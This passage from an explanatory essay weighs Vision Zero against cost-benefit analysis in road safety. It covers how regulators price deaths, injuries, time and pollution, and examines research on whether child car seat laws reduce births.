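Elvebakk also doubts that deaths on the road are unjustifiable in themselves. People die skiing, fishing and swimming, but there are relatively few calls for regulation because everyone accepts the risk as part of the activity. She then appeals to the doctrine of double effect, from Catholic theology, which holds that it may be permissible to do something good while foreseeing bad results that one does not intend. On this view, someone who builds a useful road knowing that some people will die on it has not thereby done wrong.

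Defenders of Vision Zero reply that people who use the roads choose to travel, not to put themselves in danger. Even a bungee jumper, who wants the thrill, would take a safer cord if the jump were otherwise the same. Many of those killed had little choice, since they were walking or driving carefully when someone else's car hit them. The argument from intention is not decisive either, because the usual versions of the doctrine of double effect require a good enough reason for allowing a foreseen harm, and a road builder who could have saved several lives with a cheap barrier lacks one.

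Together, these arguments refute the view that safety has absolute priority over other values, which not even Keating defends. They do not undermine his claim that a serious injury to one person matters more than a great many small conveniences to others.

### Protecting people from themselves

Critics also call Vision Zero paternalistic, meaning that it restricts people's freedom for their own good. Tingvall and Haworth want cars fitted with alcohol interlocks, which stop a drunk driver from starting the engine, along with seat-belt interlocks and speed limiters. Critics argue that such devices intrude more than laws do because they remove the driver's choice to break the law and accept the penalty.

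The usual reply, that these measures protect other people, works well for alcohol and speed. The American Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found in 1997 that about a quarter of traffic deaths among children under 15 involved alcohol. Of the child passengers killed in crashes involving a legally drunk driver, nearly two-thirds were riding with that driver.

The reply works badly for seat belts, which mainly protect the wearer, so defenders would do better to admit some paternalism there and ask how much freedom it takes away. In a Swedish study of 3,000 drivers, 82.3 per cent wore belts in cars without a reminder and 98.9 per cent in cars with one. Evidently most unbelted drivers had no settled objection to the belt. The reminder helped them do what they were already willing to do and, unlike an interlock, left the rest free to refuse.

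Heavy policing can restrict people's freedom more than any safety device. In New York, which adopted Vision Zero in 2014, police confiscated more than 900 electric bicycles in 2017, mostly from immigrant delivery workers, and issued nearly 1,800 criminal summonses. Critics say there was no credible evidence that the bicycles were causing many serious injuries. If they are right, the city was not following the Swedish policy, under which officials concentrate on whatever kills or seriously injures people and look first to street design.

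### Lives that the money could save elsewhere

Critics also object that Vision Zero takes money from other causes. Elvik's calculation that an extravagant road programme could raise total mortality is an extreme version of this objection, and it relies on an uncertain link between income and death. A simpler version avoids that link by comparing how many deaths the same money would prevent elsewhere. In the solvent industry, $60 million spent on enclosed machines saves two workers a year. The same sum spent on fans in three other industries with the same problem would save 18. *Does Overregulation Cause Underregulation?* (1981), an article about American workplace rules, argues that regulating more substances less strictly would probably lower the average cost of each death prevented.

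The strength of the objection depends on who holds the money. A road authority has a fixed budget, so every krona it spends on one junction is unavailable for the others. Tingvall accepts this, and has written that people must always take an opportunity to save life unless a more cost-effective action would bring the same safety benefit, which allows officials to compare one life-saving measure with another. By contrast, if regulators drop the rule on enclosed machines, the $60 million goes to the solvent manufacturers' shareholders and customers, and none of it buys fans for other industries. The regulators' time is limited, however, and they write no other rules during the years they defend one very strict one.

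Elvebakk points out that a government trying to minimise deaths will spend its money on busy roads, so people who use quiet roads will face higher risks. A cost-benefit analyst would usually spend it the same way, so this unfairness is no reason to prefer one approach to the other.

### The case against feasibility

The feasible standard has drawn the most determined academic criticism. In *Against Feasibility Analysis*, Masur and Posner (2010) examined one rule from the American workplace-safety agency and one from the EPA. They concluded that feasibility analysis leads to both too much regulation and too little, and that it has no justification.

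The solvent industry illustrates their worry. If its profits were $2 billion a year instead of $200 million, the sealed rooms would become feasible, and the law would require them at a cost of $202 million for each death prevented. If its profits were $15 million, requiring the fans might close most of the factories, and regulators would have to reject a precaution that prevents $85 million worth of deaths for $20 million. The law's requirements would change with the industry's profits, even though the workers and the danger stayed the same.

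Masur and Posner also raise practical objections to the feasibility standard, which *Two Cheers for Feasible Regulation* (Driesen, 2011) describes and tries to answer. One is that an agency can change the result by defining the industry more broadly or narrowly. Another is that an industry already paying for earlier rules can afford less of the next one, so the order in which regulators notice hazards affects how well they protect people. The standard's defenders also disagree about why it is right. Waisman (2016) lists justifications based on fairness, a social contract and welfare.

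Driesen's own defence concerns how widely costs are spread. Suppose that a rule costing $10 million prevents one painful death from cancer. If the makers of a million television sets pass on the cost, each buyer pays $10 more and hardly notices. If the cost closes much of an industry, 10,000 people lose their jobs, colleagues, savings and sense of control over their lives. Cost-benefit analysts usually treat the two cases alike. Driesen thinks that regulators should ignore costs spread so thinly that they seriously harm nobody, and hold back only when costs are concentrated enough to cause widespread plant closures. He adds that Masur and Posner beg the question when they define "too much" regulation as regulation whose costs exceed its benefits.

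Driesen wrote that the $10 million in the television example was more than agencies typically allowed for a life, but at $14.2 million a life, a cost-benefit analyst would now approve the rule too. The two would disagree again if the rule cost $100 million, or $100 a set. Small costs also add up, since a hundred rules that each cost a household $10 a year together cost it $1,000 a year, which matters a good deal to a poor household. Driesen partly allows for this by suggesting that legislators review the cumulative cost of whole programmes.

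He is right that the distribution of costs matters, but it does not follow that bankruptcy is the right place to stop. An analyst could give extra weight to lost jobs and deaths without letting an industry's profits determine how much protection its workers get. The British rule already gives extra weight to deaths in roughly this way.

### Setting the goal first

Critics say that defenders of Vision Zero rank safety above everything. The defenders reply that they do compromise but treat each compromise as temporary. Elvebakk is not convinced that this makes much difference. She writes that "the best one can do is one's best," whether one wants to reduce serious accidents as far as possible or to eliminate them.

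On the invented road where cars travel 1 billion kilometres a year, a cost-benefit analyst would set the speed at about 81 km/h. Tingvall and Haworth would allow 70 km/h if cars on it can collide head-on. Doubling the value of a life in the cost-benefit model also gives a speed close to 70 km/h. So far, then, Vision Zero looks much like cost-benefit analysis that gives safety more weight, and it is not far from the British rule.

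The approaches differ more over what happens next. Suppose a central barrier would prevent three-quarters of the deaths at any speed. Under Vision Zero, the limit could then rise to 100 km/h. About 2.5 people a year would die, almost the same as at 70 without the barrier, and drivers would save $86 million worth of time. The analyst would also want the barrier, and would raise the limit to about 107, but would pay no more than about $75 million a year for it, the combined value of the time and lives it would save. If it cost $100 million, the analyst would reject it and have no further reason to worry about the road. An official committed to Vision Zero would still regard the road as unfinished and have a reason to look for a cheaper barrier.

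That is a real difference, though it concerns officials' habits more than the logic of their decisions. A cost-benefit analyst could also check again in five years, and the Vision Zero official might not. The official cannot determine from the goal alone when a barrier costs too much.

Some critics fear that an unattainable goal discourages the people who have to pursue it. When researchers interviewed 20 Swedish local politicians responsible for road safety in the mid-2000s, most called Vision Zero important but unrealistic. A few saw no point in an impossible vision, while others thought Vision Zero was the only morally acceptable goal. In practice, Sweden has responded by setting interim targets with dates, each a numerical compromise.

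### What places with the policy have achieved

Sweden's government aimed to halve road deaths between 1996 and 2007, but Elvebakk judged in 2005 that the results so far were not very promising. A later target was 220 deaths in 2020, and 223 people died in 2019, or about 22 per million inhabitants. Sweden had by then reached the level that Elvik projected for 2012 under a full Vision Zero programme.

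Edvardsson Björnberg, Hansson and colleagues (2023), in *The Vision Zero Handbook*, say experience has repeatedly shown that Vision Zero reduces deaths. They add that the goal has an effect only when officials treat each serious crash as a failure that must not happen again. Those effects are hard to separate from others. Cars became safer everywhere during these years, and barriers and roundabouts save lives whether or not the people who build them follow Vision Zero. Tingvall and Haworth report that deaths in the Australian state of Victoria had already fallen in the early 1990s, mainly because of action against speeding and drink-driving.

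The most striking recent result comes from Helsinki, where city officials reported in the summer of 2025 that a full year had passed without a road death. More than half of the city's streets have a 30 km/h limit, the maximum that Tingvall and Haworth proposed for places where cars and pedestrians mix. Luck may have helped, because a single city has so few road deaths that the number varies a great deal from year to year. If Helsinki averaged two deaths a year, the chance of a year with none would be about 14 per cent; if it averaged five, the chance would be below 1 per cent. But Helsinki did not ban cars, so even a lucky year without a death is evidence against the claim that zero is impossible while people still drive.

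## How cost-benefit analysis counts harms other than death

A lower speed limit on a city street prevents some deaths, but it also prevents broken bones, lengthens journeys and makes the pavement a more pleasant place to walk. Cost-benefit analysts put a price on each of these effects and add them up:

net benefit = sum of (change in each effect × price of one unit)

Deaths enter this sum at the value of a statistical life (VSL), and the prices of other effects come from several different tools.

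### Injuries, hours and pleasant streets

The U.S. Department of Transportation (USDOT) values an injury as a fraction of the VSL, depending on its severity. The fractions go back to USDOT's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013* (2013). At the current VSL of $14.2 million they give these values:

| Severity | Example | Fraction of VSL | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Shallow cut | 0.003 | $42,600 |
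| Moderate | Broken breastbone | 0.047 | $667,000 |
| Serious | Open fracture of the upper arm | 0.105 | $1.49 million |
| Severe | Perforated windpipe | 0.266 | $3.78 million |
| Critical | Ruptured liver | 0.593 | $8.42 million |

Researchers estimated the fractions by comparing the healthy life a typical injury victim loses with the healthy life lost by someone who dies. Police at the roadside can't judge injuries that precisely, so USDOT also assigns dollar values to the broader categories on police forms. USDOT's *Benefit-Cost Analysis Guidance for Discretionary Grant Programs* (2024) values a "possible injury" at $118,000 in 2023 dollars. That is about three times the value of a minor injury, because some people who seem barely hurt turn out to have more serious injuries.

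USDOT values an hour of travel as a share of hourly income. Its *VOT Guidance Revision 1* sets the share at 50 per cent for local personal journeys by road, 70 per cent for personal journeys between cities and 100 per cent for business trips, and USDOT kept those shares in 2016. Its current guidance, *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026), values an hour in a car at $21.80 in 2024 dollars. USDOT doubles the personal rate for time spent walking, waiting or standing in a crowded bus, which people dislike more than sitting in a car.

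The same document works through a proposal to spend $50 million on separating a road from a railway. Trains delay 1,000 cars a day by two minutes each, and the average car carries 1.52 people. Seven people have died at the crossing in ten years. Preventing the delays would be worth about $403,000 a year and preventing the deaths $9.59 million a year, so 96 per cent of the benefit is safety. USDOT then discounts the sums, counting money for less the later it arrives. Ten years of benefits are worth 1.4 times the cost at its current rate of 7 per cent a year, and would be worth 1.7 times the cost at the 3.1 per cent it recommended in 2024.

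USDOT also puts a dollar value on how pleasant a street is to walk along. Researchers in Boston and San Francisco used pedestrians' choices of route to estimate how far they would go out of their way to avoid fast traffic. From this, USDOT values each 1 mph reduction in traffic speed at $0.10 per mile walked. If 2,000 people a day walk a quarter of a mile along a street, slowing its traffic from 30 to 20 mph is worth about $180,000 a year to them, as much as preventing one death about every 78 years. Values like this can be estimated only where people reveal a preference by choosing between alternatives, and such choices are harder to observe in most other areas of life.

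### Years of health

Health economists use a different unit, the *quality-adjusted life year*, or QALY. One QALY is a year in full health. A year in worse health counts for less, down to zero for a state as bad as being dead. The loss from an injury is

QALYs lost = years affected × fall in quality

To measure quality of life in a particular state of health, researchers may ask people how many years in full health they would consider as good as a longer period in that state. Someone who values ten years with chronic back pain the same as eight healthy years rates life with the pain at 0.8. A person whose quality of life falls from 1 to 0.8 for 40 years because of an injury therefore loses 8 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). The British Treasury's *Green Book*, its manual for appraising public spending, values a QALY at £70,000 in 2020–21 prices, so the loss is valued at £560,000 before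 discounting.

The health service in England uses a much lower figure than the Treasury. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which judges whether the service should pay for new treatments, long used a threshold of £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY, and in December 2025 the government agreed to raise it to £25,000 to £35,000. The Treasury's figure is an estimate of what people would pay for health, while the health service's threshold is a limit suited to a fixed budget.

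QALYs distinguish a child's death from that of a very old person, which a count of deaths can't do. But they also have the ugly implication that saving someone with a permanent disability rated at 0.7 gains 30 per cent fewer QALYs than saving someone without one, even if both would live equally long and be equally glad to be alive. American law bars Medicare, the public insurance scheme for the elderly, from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide what it covers.

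QALYs also leave out losses that don't affect health. If a rule made a hobby so tedious that people gave it up, they would lose no QALYs unless their health suffered.

### A rule that costs five million families two hours

Suppose that each year a rule prevents ten deaths and takes two hours from each of 5 million families. Preventing the deaths is worth $142 million. The families lose 10 million hours, worth $218 million at $21.80 an hour, so the rule does $76 million more harm than good. (The hourly figure is for 2024. With USDOT's VSL for that year, the net loss is $81 million.) The rule would do more good than harm if an hour were worth less than $14.20, if the VSL were above $21.8 million, or if the rule also prevented at least 51 serious injuries a year.

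If officials simplify the rule so that it takes only one hour, its benefits exceed its costs by $33 million. But the rule also makes some family activity less enjoyable, and the result depends on how the analyst treats that loss.

| Version of the rule | Deaths prevented ($ million) | Time ($ million) | Lost enjoyment ($ million) | Net benefit ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hours, enjoyment left blank | 142 | 218 | – | −76 |
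| Two hours, enjoyment at $10 a family | 142 | 218 | 50 | −126 |
| One hour, enjoyment left blank | 142 | 109 | – | +33 |
| One hour, enjoyment at $10 a family | 142 | 109 | 50 | −17 |

An analyst who leaves the enjoyment column blank has priced the loss at zero, even if several pages of the analysis describe it.

Surveys that ask families what they would pay to keep the activity as it was are no more reliable than surveys that price small risks of death. Desvousges and colleagues (1993) asked people what their households would pay to keep migrating birds from dying in ponds of waste oil. The average answer was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Respondents seem to have been expressing concern about birds rather than pricing a particular number of them. Answers also depend on how the question is worded. Horowitz and McConnell (2002) reviewed 45 studies and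 found that people demanded, on average, about seven times as much to give something up as they would pay to get it. The one-hour rule passes only if the loss is worth less than $6.60 a family, and a survey could easily be wrong by that much.

The British Treasury offers another method in its *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021). Surveys ask people how satisfied they are with their lives on a scale from 0 to 10, and a *wellbeing-year* is a change of one point for one person for one year. The Treasury values it at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000. The lower figure comes from the value of a QALY, and the upper figure from estimates of how much people's satisfaction rises with income.

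Unlike a QALY, a wellbeing-year can include lost enjoyment. Small losses shared by many people can also add up to a very large total. If the rule lowered one child's satisfaction by a hundredth of a point in each of the 5 million families, the country would lose 50,000 wellbeing-years a year, worth £650 million. If death counts as zero, a child who dies with 75 years left, at a satisfaction of 8, loses 600 wellbeing-years, so ten such deaths lose 6,000. The lost enjoyment would therefore outweigh the deaths if the rule lowered satisfaction by more than 0.0012 of a point per child.

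No survey could detect a change that small. Answers typically vary between people by about two points, so researchers would need roughly 20 million children with the rule and 20 million without it. Cost-benefit analysis can include enjoyment in principle, but here the total would depend entirely on the analyst's guess about the size of the change.

*Break-even analysis* handles this better because it doesn't require a price. The analyst adds up everything that has one, then calculates how large the unpriced effect would have to be to change the verdict:

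break-even value = gap between priced benefits and priced costs ÷ number of people or events affected

*Circular A-4* (2003), the White House budget office's instructions to agencies on regulatory analysis, recommends break-even analysis when an important effect can't be given a dollar value. For the one-hour rule, the break-even value is the $6.60 already calculated. Officials can then ask whether a typical family would give up $6.60 a year to keep the activity as it was. That is still a judgement, but it is much easier to make and to criticise than one about whether enjoyment matters more than life.

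### The rear-view camera

In 2014 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) required rear-view cameras in new cars. Reversing drivers were killing about 210 people a year, almost a third of them children under five. Congress had ordered a rule on the subject in a law named after Cameron Gulbransen, a two-year-old whose father had backed over him.

NHTSA estimated that the rule would cost between $546 million and $620 million a year and bring priced benefits of only $265 million to $396 million. It defended the rule partly by appealing to effects it had not priced. Many of the victims were very young, and the driver was often a parent or another relative, who would have to live with having killed the child.

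The gap was between $150 million and $355 million a year. NHTSA expected the rule to prevent 13 to 15 deaths a year beyond those that carmakers would prevent by fitting cameras voluntarily. If grief were the only unpriced benefit, it would have to be worth between $10 million and $27 million per death, on top of the VSL, to close the gap. Some of the victims were adults run over by strangers, so the figure for a parent's grief would have to be higher. Part of that grief may already be in the VSL, because what parents would pay to protect a child surely reflects their dread of losing the child.

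Officials have sometimes valued children's lives more highly than adults'. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission for a time valued a child's statistical life at twice an adult's, but it dropped the practice in February 2026, according to a Federal Register notice.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein ran the White House office that reviews regulations from 2009 to 2012, while NHTSA was preparing the rule. In *Rear Visibility and Some Unresolved Problems for Economic Analysis* (2019), he argues that the rule can plausibly count as a significant success even though its priced costs greatly exceeded its priced benefits. His main reason is that cameras also make driving easier, a benefit NHTSA might have included in a break-even analysis. If the rule gave cameras to 5 million cars a year that would otherwise have lacked them (an invented but reasonable number), easier parking would need to be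 worth $30 to $71 a car to close the gap, a modest amount for something a driver uses several times a day.

Sunstein also acknowledges that drivers who want easier parking can buy a camera, so it isn't clear why the government should require one. He answers that a camera is an *experience good*, meaning that people learn its value only by using it, so buyers may have underrated it in advance. This justifies the rule partly by a pleasure that people did not know they would have. A critic could use the same reasoning to defend an activity that a safety rule discourages, since children who never try it won't learn its value.

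### Blanks in the air-pollution accounts

In January 2026 the EPA decided to stop putting a dollar value on the health gains from reducing two common air pollutants, as GBH's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026) reports. The agency announced the change in its *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026), which covers a rule on new gas turbines that generate power for the grid and for data centres. The analysis states that the agency "is no longer monetizing benefits from PM2.5 and ozone". PM2.5 means particles less than 2.5 micrometres across, which people breathe deep into their lungs. The EPA says it will keep estimating tons of pollution until it is confident enough in its modelling to put a dollar value on the effects.

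EPA administrator Lee Zeldin replied to critics that the agency would still consider lives saved when setting limits. But the turbine analysis contains no estimate of health benefits, according to Health Policy Watch's *Monetary Cost of Air Pollution's Health Impacts Dropped from EPA Assessments*. When the EPA proposed the rule in November 2024, its *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2024) put a dollar value on the health effects of both pollutants and compared it with the costs.

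EPA analysts had often used a national average value per ton of pollution, although the harm depends on the weather and on how many people live downwind. The agency argues that single figures gave the public "a false sense of precision", and that the effects of pollution are least certain where the air already meets national limits.

*How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, by economists at the research institute Resources for the Future, answers these points. The EPA had published ranges and sensitivity tests for decades. The national limits are policy decisions, and most experts the agency consulted found no threshold below which fine particles become harmless. The EPA is also uncertain about costs, but it still puts a dollar figure on them, with six lines on how far the estimates may be wrong. The last point seems decisive. Uncertainty about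 a benefit is a reason to publish a wide range, and zero usually lies well outside that range.

The omission matters because these two pollutants accounted for most of the dollar benefits estimated for many air rules, including some aimed at other pollutants. In 2024 the EPA estimated that a stricter limit on fine particles would prevent up to 4,500 early deaths and bring net benefits of up to $46 billion in 2032, with as much as $77 in benefits for each dollar spent. Without the health gains, an analyst could have reported only the costs.

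The turbine rule is much smaller. It tightens the limits on nitrogen oxides for some turbines and loosens them for large, efficient ones that run part of the time. Nitrogen oxides help form fine particles and ozone. The EPA estimates that the tighter limits will cost $19.4 million and the looser ones will save $53 million to $106 million, so the rule appears simply to save money.

On the EPA's lower estimate, the looser limits save the owners of each year's new turbines about $10.4 million over the turbines' 30-year life, discounted at 3 per cent, but add 47 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. If the extra emissions last as long as the turbines, the savings exceed the harm only when a ton does less than about $11,000 of damage. USDOT, which took its pollution prices from the EPA's own earlier research, still prices a ton at about $20,000, according to a table of the 2026 federal values from California's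 transport department, Caltrans (2026). At that price, the looser limits do more harm than good, while the tighter ones repay their cost in under two years.

A ton of pollution from a power station may do less damage than a ton of exhaust on a busy street, so the looser limits could still be worthwhile. But the EPA's totals leave out the benefits of the better half of the rule and any harm from the doubtful half.

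Larger decisions have the same problem. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, from November 2026, examines the repeal of greenhouse-gas limits for power plants and cars. Those limits also reduced ordinary air pollution. The health benefits lost from the power-plant repeal alone are more than double the savings the EPA claimed for it. This estimate relies on a relationship between pollution and death that the EPA now doubts, but even without counting climate damage, the repeal would have a net benefit only if the estimate were more than twice the true value.

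In 2024, the US Department of Transportation valued a ton of carbon dioxide at about $240. Since May 2025, following an executive order, it has recommended no value, so a road that increases emissions now looks about $240 better for each added ton than it would have in 2024.

### Money as a single scale

Cost-benefit analysis gives weight to harms other than death, although critics of minimising a single quantity may suspect it of the same fault because it also ranks policies by one number. Both methods use weighted sums. Someone who minimises deaths gives a death a weight of one and everything else zero, and so ends up with a speed limit of zero. A cost-benefit analyst values a death at $14.2 million, a serious injury at $1.49 million and an hour at $21.80, and so has a reason to let people travel.

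This reply works only for effects that have a price. An analyst who prices deaths and hours but not enjoyment gives enjoyment no weight, just as someone who only minimises deaths does. The EPA's new practice treats health the same way.

Even if every effect had a price, there would be a deeper objection. On a single scale, enough minutes of delay can always outweigh a death. At the official prices, one death equals about 650,000 hours of travel, or 74 years. This makes the exchange less shocking, since it sets roughly one lifetime against another. But officials can add up tiny delays to millions of people until they justify someone's death. Keating and others who give priority to avoiding serious injury reject this reasoning.

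Some philosophers hold that certain goods are *incommensurable*, meaning that no common scale measures them both. Joseph Raz gives a test in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Suppose a family thinks a summer of camping is neither better nor worse than a safer summer at home. If the two were equal in value, adding $10 to either would make it the better option. If the family still thinks neither is better after the $10 is added, the summers are not equal in value, and there is no exchange rate between them for an analyst to find.

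Economists usually reply that officials have to choose anyway, and that every choice implies a price. A council that refuses to spend $5 million on a barrier that would prevent one death has acted as if the death mattered less than the money. This is true, but the implied price doesn't show whether the council's decision was right. The better reply is that stating prices in advance makes it harder for officials to value the same life at $1 million on one road and $50 million on another.

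Sunstein himself had argued, in *Incommensurability and Valuation in Law* (1994), that a single metric can distort how we value things. This objection is a reason to report some effects separately, in their own units, and leave the final comparison to people who must defend it, but not a reason to give up cost-benefit analysis. American rules already allow this kind of reporting. USDOT asks grant applicants to describe any effect they can't price and, where possible, state its size in physical units. The executive order behind the EPA's analysis tells agencies to consider costs and benefits that are "difficult to quantify, but nevertheless essential to consider".

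### Whose willingness to pay

Rich people will pay more than poor people to save time, just as they will to be safe, so simply adding up willingness to pay gives them more influence. Suppose a new road saves an hour each for 100 people who would each pay $100 for it, and delays by three hours each another 100 people who would pay $20 an hour to avoid it. The gains are $10,000 and the losses $6,000, so the road passes the cost-benefit test even though it causes a net loss of 200 hours.

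The campaign group Transportation for America (2022) complains that USDOT's value of time has this bias, because it rises with household income and is higher for a business traveller flying from Washington to Miami than for a commuter. USDOT mainly responds that it applies national averages to everybody, as it does with the VSL, and says this can partly or fully deal with the problem. The road in the example would fail at USDOT's uniform rate.

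National averages do not remove the bias entirely, because USDOT sets different averages for different kinds of travel. In its 2024 guidance, USDOT values an hour saved on a personal trip at $51.50 if the trip is on a high-speed train that competes with airlines, and at $19.40 if the trip is local.

Another remedy is to give more weight to money that goes to poorer people. The *Green Book* lets British analysts do this with the formula

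weight = (typical income ÷ person's income)^1.3

so that £1 counts as about £2.46 for someone on half the typical income. USDOT has no recommended approach to such weights, and says they would require detailed data on who uses each project and who pays for it.

Uniform values can also hurt the people they are meant to protect. A rule that adds $142 to the price of a product and removes a 1-in-100,000 risk of death barely passes a cost-benefit test at the official VSL. A poor buyer might sensibly prefer to face the risk and spend the $142 on heating. A uniform value is fair to poor people when someone else pays for their safety, but it is less fair when they pay for it themselves.

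Elvik raises a more basic objection, that researchers have no credible money value for life at all. Without one, neither the average nor the weights mean much. Resources for the Future replies that economists have studied the value of a statistical life for about five decades, that scientific panels have repeatedly reviewed the results, and that a recent review by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development covered 277 studies from 49 countries. The number of studies is weak evidence, since many could share the same flaw, such as people's inability to price tiny risks, which would distort surveys in every country.

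Whether the uncertainty matters depends on the decision. In 2013 USDOT told its analysts to repeat their calculations with a low VSL of $5.2 million and a high one of $12.9 million, as well as its central $9.1 million. Applying the same proportions to today's central figure gives a range of about $8 million to $20 million. The rule that takes two hours from each family passes only if the VSL is above $21.8 million, so it fails throughout the range, and someone who doubts the central figure can still reject it with some confidence. The one-hour version passes only if the VSL is above $10.9 million, so it passes at the central figure but fails at the low one, even without counting the lost enjoyment.

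## Family size: child car seat laws and births that do not happen

A family that loses an afternoon or some enjoyment to a safety rule at least knows what it has lost. A rule may also lead a couple not to have a child they would otherwise have had. Official guidance sets monetary values for injuries, travel time and pollution but not for such an *averted birth*, and philosophers disagree about whether it is a loss.

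American car seat laws are the best-known example. Every state requires young children to ride in a safety seat or, when older, on a booster, which lifts them so that an adult belt fits. The first laws typically covered children up to about age three, and the typical limit is now eight. Every change to the state limits recorded in *Car Seats as Contraception* (Nickerson and Solomon, 2020) was an increase. Many cars can't easily hold three child seats side by side, so a couple with two young children may have to buy a minivan or a large SUV before having a third.

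National Review's *Car Seats, Baby Bust* credits this observation to an earlier book by the journalist Jonathan Last. Nickerson and Solomon, two finance professors, tried to measure how many couples stop at two children because of car seat laws.

### How the study works

Nickerson and Solomon inferred when women had given birth from census surveys, which record who lives in a household on one date. Ideally, they would have had data following a large group of women through their childbearing years. If a woman lived with a three-year-old and a five-year-old, they inferred that she had given birth three and five years earlier and in no other year. For nearly 4 million women aged 35 or under, this produced 69.7 million yearly records from 1973 to 2017, each showing whether a woman had a baby that year. They then read the history of every state's law to find out which children had needed car seats.

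Suppose two families in different states each have a four-year-old and a six-year-old. Where the age limit for car seats is five, only the four-year-old needs one, so a baby would mean a second seat. Where the limit is eight, both children need seats, so a baby would mean a third. If the laws affect births, couples like these should have fewer babies under the higher limit. Nickerson and Solomon controlled for the children's ages and for the mother's age, race, education and income. They also controlled for the birth rate among women with the same number of children in the same county and year, so a general move towards smaller families would not produce the result.

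In a given year, about 9.36 per cent of the women with two children had another baby. When the law required both children to be in car seats, the chance was 0.73 percentage points lower, a fall of about one-thirteenth. If crowding in the back seat is the cause, the effect should disappear in families that have room.

| Family | Expected effect of the law | Estimated change in yearly chance of a birth (percentage points) |
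|---|---|---|
| Two children, both in seats | Fall | −0.73 |
| The same, using only records since 2000 | Fall | −0.48 |
| Two children, one in a seat | None | +0.18 |
| One child, in a seat | None | −0.28 |
| Two children in seats, no car | None | +0.8 |
| Two children in seats, no man in the household | Little or none | +1.1 |

The theory predicts no effect for families with only one child in a seat, and the estimates for these families are not statistically distinguishable from zero. For families with a single child, though, the estimate is so imprecise that the true fall in births could be as large as the main effect.

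The last two rows are harder to explain. Nickerson and Solomon take them as support, because births fall only where a family has a car and a second adult in the front. But a car seat law should have almost no effect on a household without a car, and it appears to raise births there by nearly as much as it lowers them in households with one. Robert VerBruggen, in the Institute for Family Studies' *This Item in Your Back Seat Might Reduce the Number of Kids*, calls the result for single mothers "pretty bizarre" and wonders whether there is a mistake. An error of 0.8 points where the right answer is close to zero suggests the method could be off by as much as the effect it is meant to detect.

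Some couples may only postpone a third child until their eldest no longer needs a car seat. To allow for this, Nickerson and Solomon simulated women's lives year by year under different laws and estimated that about 71 per cent of the fall in births is permanent. On that basis, the laws averted about 8,000 births in 2017 and 145,000 since 1980. The journal version, Nickerson and Solomon (2024), gives the same totals. If the smaller effect since 2000 is correct, scaling down in proportion gives about 5,200 averted births in 2017.

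Even 8,000 is only about 0.2 per cent of American births that year, so the laws can explain very little of the fall in the birth rate. Bradley, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *What's Behind Declining Birth Rates in the U.S.?*, point instead to a sharp drop in the desire for children among the youngest women and to growing medical difficulty in having them.

### Would a law really stop a couple at two?

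The blogger jefftk (2020), in *Three car seats?*, doubts that families need a larger car to fit three car seats. Three 17-inch seats, at about $50 each, take up 51 inches. By the makers' figures, the back of a Toyota Corolla is 52 inches wide and the back of a Hyundai Elantra is 55. But VerBruggen's family owned an Elantra, and their two car seats and a booster did not fit.

Both accounts can be true, because most parents start with whatever seats they already own. In *Car Seats Three Across*, jefftk fit a baby and two older children into one row using three seats chosen for their narrowness. Finding narrow seats isn't simple, because "slim" is a marketing term and some slim seats are no narrower than the regular version, according to Consumer Reports. Consumer Reports notes elsewhere that humps and hinges in the middle of the back seat can also prevent a good fit.

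Because narrow seats exist, the laws need not stop anyone from having a baby, but they may still put some couples off. The estimate requires them to put off only one in thirteen of the couples who would have had a baby that year. Hart, Bergsvik and colleagues (2023), in *Causal analysis of policy effects on fertility*, found that financial incentives raise births in a range of countries, so it is also plausible that an unexpected cost would lower them.

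Providing narrow car seats could also be a cheap remedy. American women have roughly 600,000 third babies a year. Giving each of those families three $50 seats would cost $90 million a year, or about $11,000 for each of the 8,000 averted births. If births then did not rise, the width of car seats was probably not the obstacle.

Another doubt is that many parents don't know the law, so it can't influence them directly. It might still reach them through doctors or other parents, but such advice crosses state borders, and the study relies heavily on differences between states. If most parents follow national advice, the laws should have little effect on either births or deaths.

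The most serious objection seems to be that parents have become more protective over the decades, which could lead voters to want stricter laws and couples to want fewer children. The controls remove much of this effect because they absorb any trend shared by all two-child families in a county, but they would not remove a trend limited to families with two young children. Nickerson and Solomon allow for the children's ages, but assume that the pattern by age stayed the same from the 1970s to 2017. If couples with two small children began to wait longer for a third while the limits were rising, the estimated effect of the laws would include some of that change. However, protective parents may not have fewer children. Murray (2026), in *"Intensive Parents" Are Propping Up The Birth Rate*, reports new research suggesting that they have more.

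VerBruggen adds that the surveys miss children who don't live with their mother, so if a strict law led a divorced mother to leave a child with the father, the study would treat that child as never born.

In 2020 he advised readers to wait for publication and for others to confirm the result. The study was published in 2024, but no independent replication seems to have appeared by December 2026. Politicians and columnists did not wait for that confirmation. The Joint Economic Committee's *Cars, Kids, and Unintended Costs* (2020) brought the finding to the US Congress within months. *California versus babies* (Carney, 2026) makes the same kind of argument against a California law that takes effect in January 2027. According to *California's New Child Seat Belt Law* (Marsden, 2026), children aged 8 to 16 will have to pass a five-part fit test before using an ordinary belt.

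### Larger cars

If the laws make a third child more expensive, we would expect some families to have one anyway and buy a bigger car. Fillmore, Hall and Ho (2021), in *Do Car Seat Laws Cause People to Buy Larger Cars?*, looked for this in two national household surveys. Their unfinished draft leaves the cost per child and other main figures blank.

Families with two or three children were more likely than childless households to own a van or SUV, and the gap was about 8 percentage points wider where the law covered children of four and over. Families with one child also bought more large vehicles under these laws, though the effect was smaller. Lack of room for car seats across the back does not explain that well, but large vehicles are also easier to lift a child into.

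The evidence is weaker than it looks. State totals do not show more large vehicles where the limits are higher. The main equation accounts for changes over time in each state, but not for a nationwide shift in tastes that affected only parents. American parents were moving to minivans and SUVs in the decades when the limits rose, so the estimated effect of the laws could include part of that shift.

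### Is a seat safer than a belt?

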